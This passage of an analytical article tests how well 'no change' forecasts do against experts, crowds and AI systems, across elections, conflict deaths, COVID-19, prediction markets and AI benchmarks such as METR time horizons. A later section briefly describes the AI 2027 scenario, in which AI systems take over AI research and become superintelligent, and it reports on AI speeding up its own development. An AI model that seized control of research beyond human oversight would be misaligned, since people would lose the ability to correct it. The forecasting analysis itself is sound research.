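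The claim that "the status quo always wins" has been even less reliable in Britain. Before 2016, the UK had held 13 non-local referendums, and change had won six.

### Governing parties in 2024 and the 2026 midterms

In 2024, voters in many democracies turned against whoever was in office. The table shows the national vote share of the governing party or its presidential candidate in some prominent cases. Japan's figures are for the party-list vote.

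| Country | Governing party | Previous share | 2024 share | Stayed in power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Conservatives | 43.6% | 23.7% | No |
| South Africa | African National Congress | 57.5% | 40.2% | Yes, in a coalition |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats | 34.7% | 26.7% | Yes, without a majority |
| United States | Democrats | 51.3% | 48.3% | No |
| India | Bharatiya Janata Party | 37.4% | 36.6% | Yes, relying on allies |
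| Mexico | Morena | 53.2% | 59.8% | Yes |

A forecast that repeated the last result would have missed by about nine points on average, and by 20 in Britain. A forecast that the incumbent would stay in power would have been right in four of the six countries, but in three of those the governing party needed other parties' support. The six are well-known cases, not a random sample. Adding Botswana would lower the share of incumbents who stayed in power, because the party that had governed there since independence in 1966 lost.

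High inflation probably explains some of these losses, since most of these governments were in office during the price rises of 2021 to 2023. But governing parties also tend to lose votes in ordinary times. A forecaster who expected each governing party to lose some support would have been right about the direction in five of the six countries without knowing anything about 2024.

There were two conflicting status quo forecasts for the US midterm elections of November 2026. One was that Republicans, who held the presidency and both houses of Congress, would keep both houses. The other was that the president's party would lose seats, as it usually had in past midterms. Democrats won both houses, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale, so only the second forecast was correct.

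In the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost seats in the House of Representatives 18 times, while the House stayed under the same party's control 13 times. The pattern of losses is therefore more reliable than the persistence of control, but a forecaster can't predict who will control the House from it alone, because that also depends on the size of the majority. Republicans had won 220 of the 435 seats in 2024, so a net loss of three was enough to end their control.

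## Forecasting contests that included a no-change entry

Researchers who compare forecasting rules after the outcomes are known can choose which elections or recessions to include. Entrants in a forecasting contest have less room to do this, because they all answer the same questions and commit to their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The organizers can score a no-change forecast alongside the entries, but they also choose the questions, and their choice can favor or handicap the no-change forecast.

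### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions and published the results in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects such as the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between states. Some accounts give 82,000, probably because they count a separate probability for each possible answer.

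Most questions had three possible answers. Collins gives these examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*: a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those from four other sources.

| Rival | Result |
|---|---|
| Berkeley undergraduates | Experts did much better |
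| Equal odds on all three answers | Experts did barely better |
| Rules that extend the recent past | Experts did slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Experts did far worse |

The rules in the third row predicted more of the same, which can mean a constant level or a constant trend. The result therefore supports simple extrapolation in general more than the no-change forecast.

Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Tetlock asked hard questions and offered only plausible answers, so the experts couldn't show that they would rule out absurd ones, such as growth of a million percent. The experts also had little at stake in the survey and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. These points help explain why equal odds did so well, but they are a weaker excuse for losing to extrapolation, which was applied to the same questions and used much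 less information.

One of Tetlock's exercises suggests why people can overestimate the chance of change. Experts gave probabilities for whether Canada would break up, and these added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock split the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average. Each scenario seemed plausible on its own. For the experts with the most flexible style of thinking, who had been the better forecasters, the total was 2.09.

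### Tournaments with trained teams

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. The project trained its volunteers, put some into groups and combined their forecasts.

In the training, people learned to use the kind of rule that had beaten the experts, such as looking up how often similar events had happened or, for questions about numbers, extending past values. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that trained forecasters were 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. The forecasters also worked under better conditions than Tetlock's experts, because they could update their answers as news arrived and saw their scores.

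The tournament is a poor test of the no-change forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable probability estimate lay between 10% and 90%. That excluded most of the questions on which "nothing will change" is almost certain to be right. It also excluded long shots, where the rule's failures are most serious.

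### The M competitions

The M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis started in 1982, test forecasting methods on numerical series instead of political questions. The fourth, M4, used 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields, and its main benchmark was a no-change forecast adjusted for seasonal patterns. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that the winner's error was 18% lower than the benchmark's. Without the seasonal adjustment, the no-change forecast had an error about 6% higher than the benchmark's.

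An average of three standard smoothing methods was far simpler than the winning method and nearly as accurate. Its error was 10% lower than the benchmark's, and only 17 of the 49 entries did better. Of the six entries that used only machine learning, just one beat the seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

| Contest | Subject | Simple rival | Entrants who beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 (2018) | 100,000 varied series | Average of three smoothing methods | 35% of 49 |
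| M5 (2020) | Walmart sales, up to 28 days ahead | No change | 48% of 5,507 |
| M5 (2020) | Walmart sales, up to 28 days ahead | Same as the matching weekday last week | 36% of 5,507 |
| M6 (2022–23) | Relative returns of 100 shares and funds | Equal odds | 23% of 163 |

The M5 figures probably understate what a competent forecaster can do, because anyone could enter online and many people did so casually. The best entries used machine learning and beat the simple rules by a wide margin. The low share of successful entrants therefore shows only that beating the baseline is difficult for a typical entrant.

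M6 is more like the exchange-rate tests. Every four weeks for a year, entrants gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth, the second fifth and so on. The benchmark gave 20% to each, which is the right forecast for someone who can't tell which assets will do better. Traders had already acted on most of what the entrants knew, so more than three quarters of the teams would have scored better by submitting the benchmark forecast, and the winner's score was only about 2% better than the benchmark's.

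### Deaths in armed conflict

A no-change forecast suits conflict deaths because most places are at peace and stay that way. ViEWS, a research project that produces early warnings of violence, held a contest to predict *changes* in the number of deaths in African conflicts. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) report in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* that 15 international teams took part. The teams had data up to August 2020 and forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021.

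Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that the no-change forecast beat most, but not all, of the models on common measures of error. One measure also penalized getting the direction of change wrong, which should have helped the models. Even so, the no-change forecast for October 2020 beat every country-level model on that measure, though two entries beat it in forecasts for grid cells about 55 km wide. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* nevertheless reports that models predicted changes better than a baseline. That baseline was probably the organizers' own benchmark model, which every country-level entry beat.

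Much of this depends on the measure of error. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a place with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, which gives an average of 1.2 deaths.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 1.2 | 144.0 |
| 1.2 deaths | 2.4 | 142.6 |

A forecaster who knows the true risk and raises the forecast to 1.2 doubles the absolute error and reduces the squared error by only 1%. On either measure, the forecaster gains little from knowing that this place is more dangerous than its neighbor. Such places dominate the average, because 87% of monthly country figures and 99% of monthly grid-cell figures in ViEWS's data are zero.

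Where violence did change, the no-change forecast was wrong by the full size of the change. Fighting in the Ethiopian region of Tigray broke out again in November 2020 and killed more than 1,300 people in one month, and a forecast that repeated August's figure could give no warning. The models offered little help with such cases either, and Hegre and colleagues write that even very sophisticated ones tend to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places. Any advantage the models had was mainly in places that were already violent.

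The second contest therefore asked for a range of possible death counts with their probabilities. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries in June 2024 for the twelve months from July. Two entries used only each country's past death counts. They are a probabilistic version of assuming the present persists, since they allow for the rises and falls a country has already had but can't predict an unprecedented war.

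### COVID-19 cases and deaths

A no-change forecast works less well in an epidemic, because infections multiply. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of research groups. Its baseline forecast repeated the latest weekly count, with an uncertainty range based on the size of past weekly changes.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models' forecasts of deaths with a no-change baseline from April 2020 to October 2021. Two thirds of the models were more accurate than the baseline. A combination of all the groups' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors grew with the forecast horizon and were three to five times larger at 20 weeks than at one week.

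Case forecasts were less reliable than death forecasts. Deaths follow reported cases by a few weeks, so recent case counts help forecasters predict deaths two weeks ahead. Cases have no such early signal. In *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that most forecasts up to four weeks ahead beat the baseline, but that forecasts did worst when cases were rising or falling fast. During the growth of three large waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell within the ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

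In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) found that about two thirds of the case models they studied failed to beat a constant count, and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. They divided each error by the actual number of cases, which penalizes overestimates more. A forecast of 200 when 100 cases occur is off by 100%, while a forecast of 100 when 200 occur is off by only 50%. Models that predicted a continued rise after cases had peaked therefore received large errors, which may partly explain why these results were worse than those of Lopez and colleagues.

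During the Omicron wave, the United States reported about 120,000 new cases a day in mid-December 2021, 800,000 in mid-January and 140,000 in mid-February. A no-change forecast for one month ahead was too low by a factor of almost seven if made in December, and too high by a factor of almost six if made in January. The December forecast for February was nearly right because cases had risen and fallen back in between, so someone who checked only the two-month forecast would have missed the wave.

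### How often the answer is no

Online platforms now produce thousands of yes/no questions a year, and many ask whether something will change by a deadline. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of people and language models, draws half its questions from such platforms. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) examined 200 of these platform questions from two rounds in late 2025, and only 25 resolved "Yes".

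| Source | Questions | Resolved "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 126 | 11% |
| Manifold | 44 | 18% |
| Metaculus | 20 | 15% |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 10 | 0% |
| KalshiBench (questions from Kalshi) | 1,531 | 42% |

The last row comes from a different test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). The share of "Yes" answers there was over three times as high, so no single figure describes how often the status quo holds. The status quo answer can also be "Yes". ForecastBench asks whether certain swimmers will still hold their world records, and "Yes" was both the status quo answer and the correct one for all five such questions in Murphy's sample.

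Researchers compare forecasters on these questions using the Brier score, the mean squared error of a probability when "Yes" counts as 1 and "No" as 0. The table converts Murphy's results for the 200 platform questions into Brier scores and adds two constant forecasts. The last column is the skill score against always answering "No".

| Forecast | Brier score | Skill against always "No" |
|---|---|---|
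| Murphy's system, with the market price | 0.022 | 0.82 |
| Cassi, a specialized AI system | 0.032 | 0.74 |
| The market price alone | 0.034 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, with the market price | 0.038 | 0.69 |
| Always "No" | 0.125 | 0 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | −1.00 |

Always answering "No" was right on seven questions in eight, but its squared error was more than three times that of the market price, because traders know which few questions are likely to resolve "Yes". Copying the market price is also a no-change forecast, but it assumes that traders' opinions will stay the same, rather than the world. Only Murphy's system beat the market price by a statistically significant margin. Murphy ran the system on past questions, with filters that kept out almost all later information, while the rival entries came from the public leaderboard.

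In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The two entries closest to significantly beating the price were Cassi's system and the median of a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. On 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a skill of 0.17. Dominus used the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later than the price the forecasters saw.

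The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, whose forecasts date from 2024. Both the people and the models saw the market price, so much of their accuracy may come from it. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the price. On a scale where a constant 50% scores 50, their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without. Submitting the price they saw would have scored 70.9.

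ForecastBench's other questions are mostly about whether a number will be higher on a later date than it is now. The no-change forecast loses its advantage on these questions, because predicting that a share price will stay at $30 doesn't help you judge whether it will end above or below $30. For share prices, Murphy found nothing better than answering 50%. For temperatures at French weather stations, the historical average was useful. A rule that counted how often past temperatures near the same calendar date had exceeded today's scored 59.1, compared with 51.0 for Cassi's AI system.

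Metaculus, which runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, tells its in-house bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". In spring 2026, none of these bots finished in the top ten, though the best of them placed in the top 20 of 173. These rankings don't show whether the instruction helped, because the other systems differed in many ways. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals in spring and 0.26 behind in summer. Neither gap was statistically significant.

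Beating a constant 50% forecast is weak evidence of skill on such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that Metaculus's professionals did so by 0.13 Brier points. Always answering "No" would give the same improvement if only 12% of questions resolved "Yes". The professionals may well have faced a more even mix, but measuring how much they added requires scoring a no-change entry on the same questions.

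### "Nothing ever happens"

Some people who follow prediction markets turn the low rate of "Yes" answers into a general rule, "nothing ever happens". The rule has some support, since deadlines pass, plans slip and most of what alarming headlines warn about doesn't happen. Crowds can also expect too much change. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) collected 6,272 questions that people had asked about themselves on a play-money market and found that traders overestimated how often the askers would achieve their goals.

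But the rule's success rate depends largely on how the questions are written. A market on an election with ten candidates may consist of ten yes/no questions, nine of which must resolve "No" even if the government falls. Short deadlines also raise the share of "No" answers. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counted 199 markets on armed conflict that resolve daily or weekly. If a country has a 5% chance of attacking its neighbor in any given week, "No" will be correct for about 95% of weekly questions on whether it attacks.

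| Question | Number asked in a year | Chance that "No" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Will it attack this week? | 52 | 95% each |
| Will it attack this year? | 1 | 7% |

The danger is the same in both rows. A forecaster who always answers "No" looks excellent on the weekly questions and is very likely to miss the war. ForecastBench leans the same way, because the questions that have resolved so far skew towards the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. (Good Judgment sells human forecasting services, so it has an interest in the comparison.)

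Counting correct answers also gives a question about a minor law the same weight as one about a pandemic. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, accepts the no-change rule as a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but argues that it fails when an event has no close precedent. The main example is from early 2020, when Vox asked whether the new coronavirus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No". A week later the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote that it was too soon to reassure anyone, and that deaths could reach the tens of thousands. Her figure was still far too low, but it gave readers a reason to prepare.

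COVID-19 is one case, and Zucker chose it because the rule failed. A fair test of the rule would also count the outbreaks that faded. Even so, a forecaster can think a pandemic unlikely and still prepare for it, just as it can make sense to carry an umbrella when rain is unlikely.

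## AI forecasts whose outcomes are known

Contest questions about world events are mostly about whether something will change, which it usually doesn't, while questions about AI progress are mostly about how far a number will rise. The best-documented test is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, which asked people at the end of 2024 to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, analyzed the results with the organizers.

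### The 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered forecasting questions between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Five questions were about the best score any AI system would achieve by the end of 2025 on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems).

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A solution scores 0 if it performs as well as the starting code and 1 if it performs as well as an expert engineer's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported faults in real Python software for the AI to fix. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, of which students completed 72.4%. FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

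Two other questions were about AI's effects on the world. The first was what the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) of the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be. The second was what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill against no change |
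|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| Combined revenue | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.40 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.86 |

The skill scores use absolute errors because each measure has only one outcome. The no-change forecast was less accurate than the forecasters on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On public concern, however, the forecasters' error was almost eight times that of the no-change forecast.

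The benchmark questions were hard for a no-change forecast to win, because a best score to date can't fall. A forecast of a rise beats no change unless the predicted rise is more than twice the actual one. No change came closest to winning on SWE-bench. The best score there rose 9.2 points from the starting value in the table, so a forecast above 90.1% would have done worse than no change.

### Which starting value to use

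Some of the starting values changed after people had begun to answer. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The best reported score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench. The RE-Bench figure rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

The choice of starting score matters most for SWE-bench. Binksmith and colleagues don't accept o3's 71.7%, because the model had five attempts at each problem and the survey's rules allowed one. The best score under those rules in December 2024 was 62%, and starting from it raises the forecasters' skill from 0.23 to 0.62. For Cybench, the survey gave 35% as the best score, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. Starting from 45% lowers the forecasters' skill from 0.57 to 0.46.

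Respondents also saw an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's August revenue. Epoch AI worked out the $6.4 billion in the table with hindsight.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement guessed about 30 points too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed about 10 points too high. The combined median fell between the two groups and happened to match the outcome almost exactly.

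### Extending the trend instead

A no-change forecast is easy to beat when numbers are rising this fast. The survey's background material gives earlier values for two of the measures, so the forecasts can also be compared with trend persistence. The best OSWorld score was 12.2% in April 2024, and the companies' combined revenue was about $1.7 billion in late 2023. A forecaster could extend either the yearly increase or the yearly percentage growth.

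| Forecast for the end of 2025 | OSWorld | Combined revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.5% | $6.4 billion |
| Same yearly increase | 43% | $11 billion |
| Median forecast | 60% | $16 billion |
| Same percentage growth | 69% | $24 billion |
| Outcome | 72.6% | $30.4 billion |

Assuming constant percentage growth was more accurate than the median forecaster on both measures, and its error on revenue was less than half the median forecaster's. Many respondents extrapolated revenue but assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, when it had recently been growing almost fourfold and went on to grow 4.8-fold.

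Assuming that scores will keep rising at the same pace can't work for long on a test with a maximum score. Under that assumption, OSWorld scores would have passed 100% within a few months of the end of 2025. SWE-bench scores rose by seven points in December 2024, and at that pace they would have reached 100% by June 2025. They ended 2025 at 80.9%, and Epoch AI found that all the models it had run had together solved only 87% of the problems.

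### Public concern and risk levels

Respondents expected Gallup's measure of public concern about technology to more than quadruple. It barely moved, and a forecast that repeated the latest figure was off by less than 0.2 points. AI did advance about as fast as respondents had predicted, but people can notice a technology improving without ranking it above inflation or immigration, and Gallup's figure depends on what else is worrying them that month. Epoch AI also suspects that many respondents simply picked a small round number.

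The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped one of those areas, persuasion, during the year.

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |

Someone certain of no change would have been wrong on all three questions, for a Brier score of 1. The median forecasts score 0.26, which is far better than that but slightly worse than answering 50% to every question (0.25). When OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected that they wouldn't be able to resolve the weapons question. Without that question, the forecasters' score improves to 0.14.

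### How much the survey shows

Five wins on benchmarks provide much less evidence than five independent tests would, because a handful of companies built the models that set most of the best scores, and a model that is good at fixing software tends to be good at hacking tasks too. A year of slow progress at those companies would have lowered all five outcomes.

The respondents were not typical either. They mostly heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and people with that outlook will forecast well in any year of fast progress. Within the sample, though, they scored about the same as those who expected such machines later.

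Some outcomes are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its starting and final scores come from partly different tests.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue. Even a group that expected fast progress was too sure that revenue wouldn't grow as much as it did.

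### METR's task lengths

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known trend in AI forecasting. Its staff pay software professionals to attempt a set of tasks and record how long they take. They give AI systems the same tasks and fit a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time humans took. A system's score is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%. METR calls this score a "time horizon". It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works or how far ahead a forecast looks.

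METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown by a roughly constant percentage, so assuming the trend persists means assuming a constant doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the best model in March 2025 could complete tasks of about 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so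 far)* estimated a doubling time of 210 days over the long run and 135 days for 2025. By January 2026 the best model had reached about five hours, and METR estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

The table projects each of these forward to November 2026.

| Forecast made in | Task length then (no change) | With the long-run doubling time (7 months) | With the recent doubling time (4 to 4.4 months) |
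|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 50 minutes | 6 hours | 27 hours |
| August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours |
| January 2026 | 5 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. All nine forecasts were below the outcome of about 40 hours. Those that extended the recent trend were too low by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, those that extended the long-run trend by a factor of 3 to 7, and those that assumed no change by a factor of 8 to 48.

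In March 2025, forecasting from the recent trend was the riskier choice because the estimate rested on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026). The recent trend still gave the better forecast because the growth rate had actually changed. The same article expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand one method of training, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

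Expecting even faster growth had been a mistake a year earlier. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that task lengths might reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times the length GPT-5 reached.

Forecasters who knew the trend well still hedged towards the slower rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made in January, when the time horizon was five hours and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is at the top of Cotra's range.

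### What the trend leaves out

METR's estimates become less certain as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, so the November figure is based on a different task set from the starting values in the table.

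The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the lengths themselves are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

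Equal doublings of an AI time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size. A skill score of 0.74 on OSWorld thus describes forecasts of OSWorld points and doesn't mean that forecasters foresaw 74% of the improvement in AI.

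The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, examines abilities that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

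Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. Naam extended the trend to September 2026 and got 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which works out to 12 minutes. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because Naam had to derive the 26.7 hours from another index of AI ability and lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. But a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a forecast of METR's number as a forecast of what AI will do in an office.

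### The 2022 tournament

The surveys above began when AI was already widely known to be improving quickly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an earlier test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their forecasts over four months. They finished on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

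One of their questions was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This took less than three years, while the AI experts had expected seven or eight. A forecast that no AI would reach the standard that year was right in 2023 and 2024 but wrong in 2025.

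*Futures of Intelligence* (2026), an anonymous compilation, cites a retrospective analysis that found that both groups showed the same tendency to expect too little progress across benchmark questions for 2022 to 2025. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions about politics and economics, where leaning towards the status quo usually improves accuracy. Some teams in the tournament objected that relying on the recent pace of AI progress gave too much weight to the recent past, but for these questions the recent past was the better guide.

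The tournament's most important AI forecasts haven't resolved. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts 2046, for an AI that could pass four demanding tests, including a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it as a machine. Answers also depended heavily on the wording. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, but in a follow-up survey that defined it differently, they gave only a 13% chance that it would arrive by 2070. Forecasters were too slow on the mathematics question, which suggests that their longer-range forecasts may be too late as well, but it can't show by how much.

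### AI 2027 and the sceptics

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, so the figure depends on the weighting. The group graded its own work, but it published each prediction and its outcome.

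A no-change forecast beat the scenario on SWE-bench. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The scenario was off by 10.5 points and the no-change forecast by 2.5, which gives the scenario a skill score of −3.2. Its financial forecasts were much more accurate. It predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would be $18 billion at the end of the year, and it was about $20 billion, up from $5.5 billion a year earlier. It also predicted that OpenAI would be valued at $500 billion by June, which happened in October.

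That scorecard is already out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI's ability to write software on its own had improved faster than the authors expected in the previous three to five months. *AI 2027* projected that at the end of 2026, AI would be speeding up progress in AI software research by a factor of 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November METR study, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz reads this as several months ahead of the scenario, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing and Anthropic withheld some of the evidence.

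Sceptics have published fewer predictions that anyone can score. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025), a direct reply to *AI 2027*, is an exception. Most of its predictions describe a world much like 2025. Lunt predicts that by the end of 2027 AI won't be "meaningfully self-improving", it won't substantially speed up software projects, and people will broadly accept that language models have reached a plateau. So far METR's results count against the plateau and the claim about self-improvement, but the models' poor performance on judgment fits Lunt's view that they are weak at original thinking. Several predictions, such as "nothing particularly scary happens", will be hard to settle even at the end of 2027.

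The annual State of AI Report makes predictions and grades them the following year. In 2024 it predicted that no challenger would meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position in the AI chip market, and a year later it marked that prediction correct. It also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. A no-change forecast would have been right about Nvidia and $1.6 billion too low on humanoid robots, which is still closer than a forecast of decline.

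### Forecasts due at the end of 2026

AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026. The survey closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but the results aren't out because the questions refer to the end of December. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizon. In March, traders on a Manifold market that copies this question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave a 70% chance to a figure below 4.5 months and a 5% chance to one above seven months.

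A broader group gave more cautious forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May, the institute asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. A seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours, so experts and superforecasters in effect extended the old trend, more than a year after METR first suggested that it had sped up. The faster doubling time of 4.3 months gives almost 6 hours. If Naam's figure of 26.7 hours for September is even roughly right, all three groups' forecasts were much too low.

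## AI scenarios in which capabilities stall or slow

Governments also plan with AI scenarios. These usually come without probabilities, so they have to be tested by checking whether the conditions assumed to stay constant have changed.

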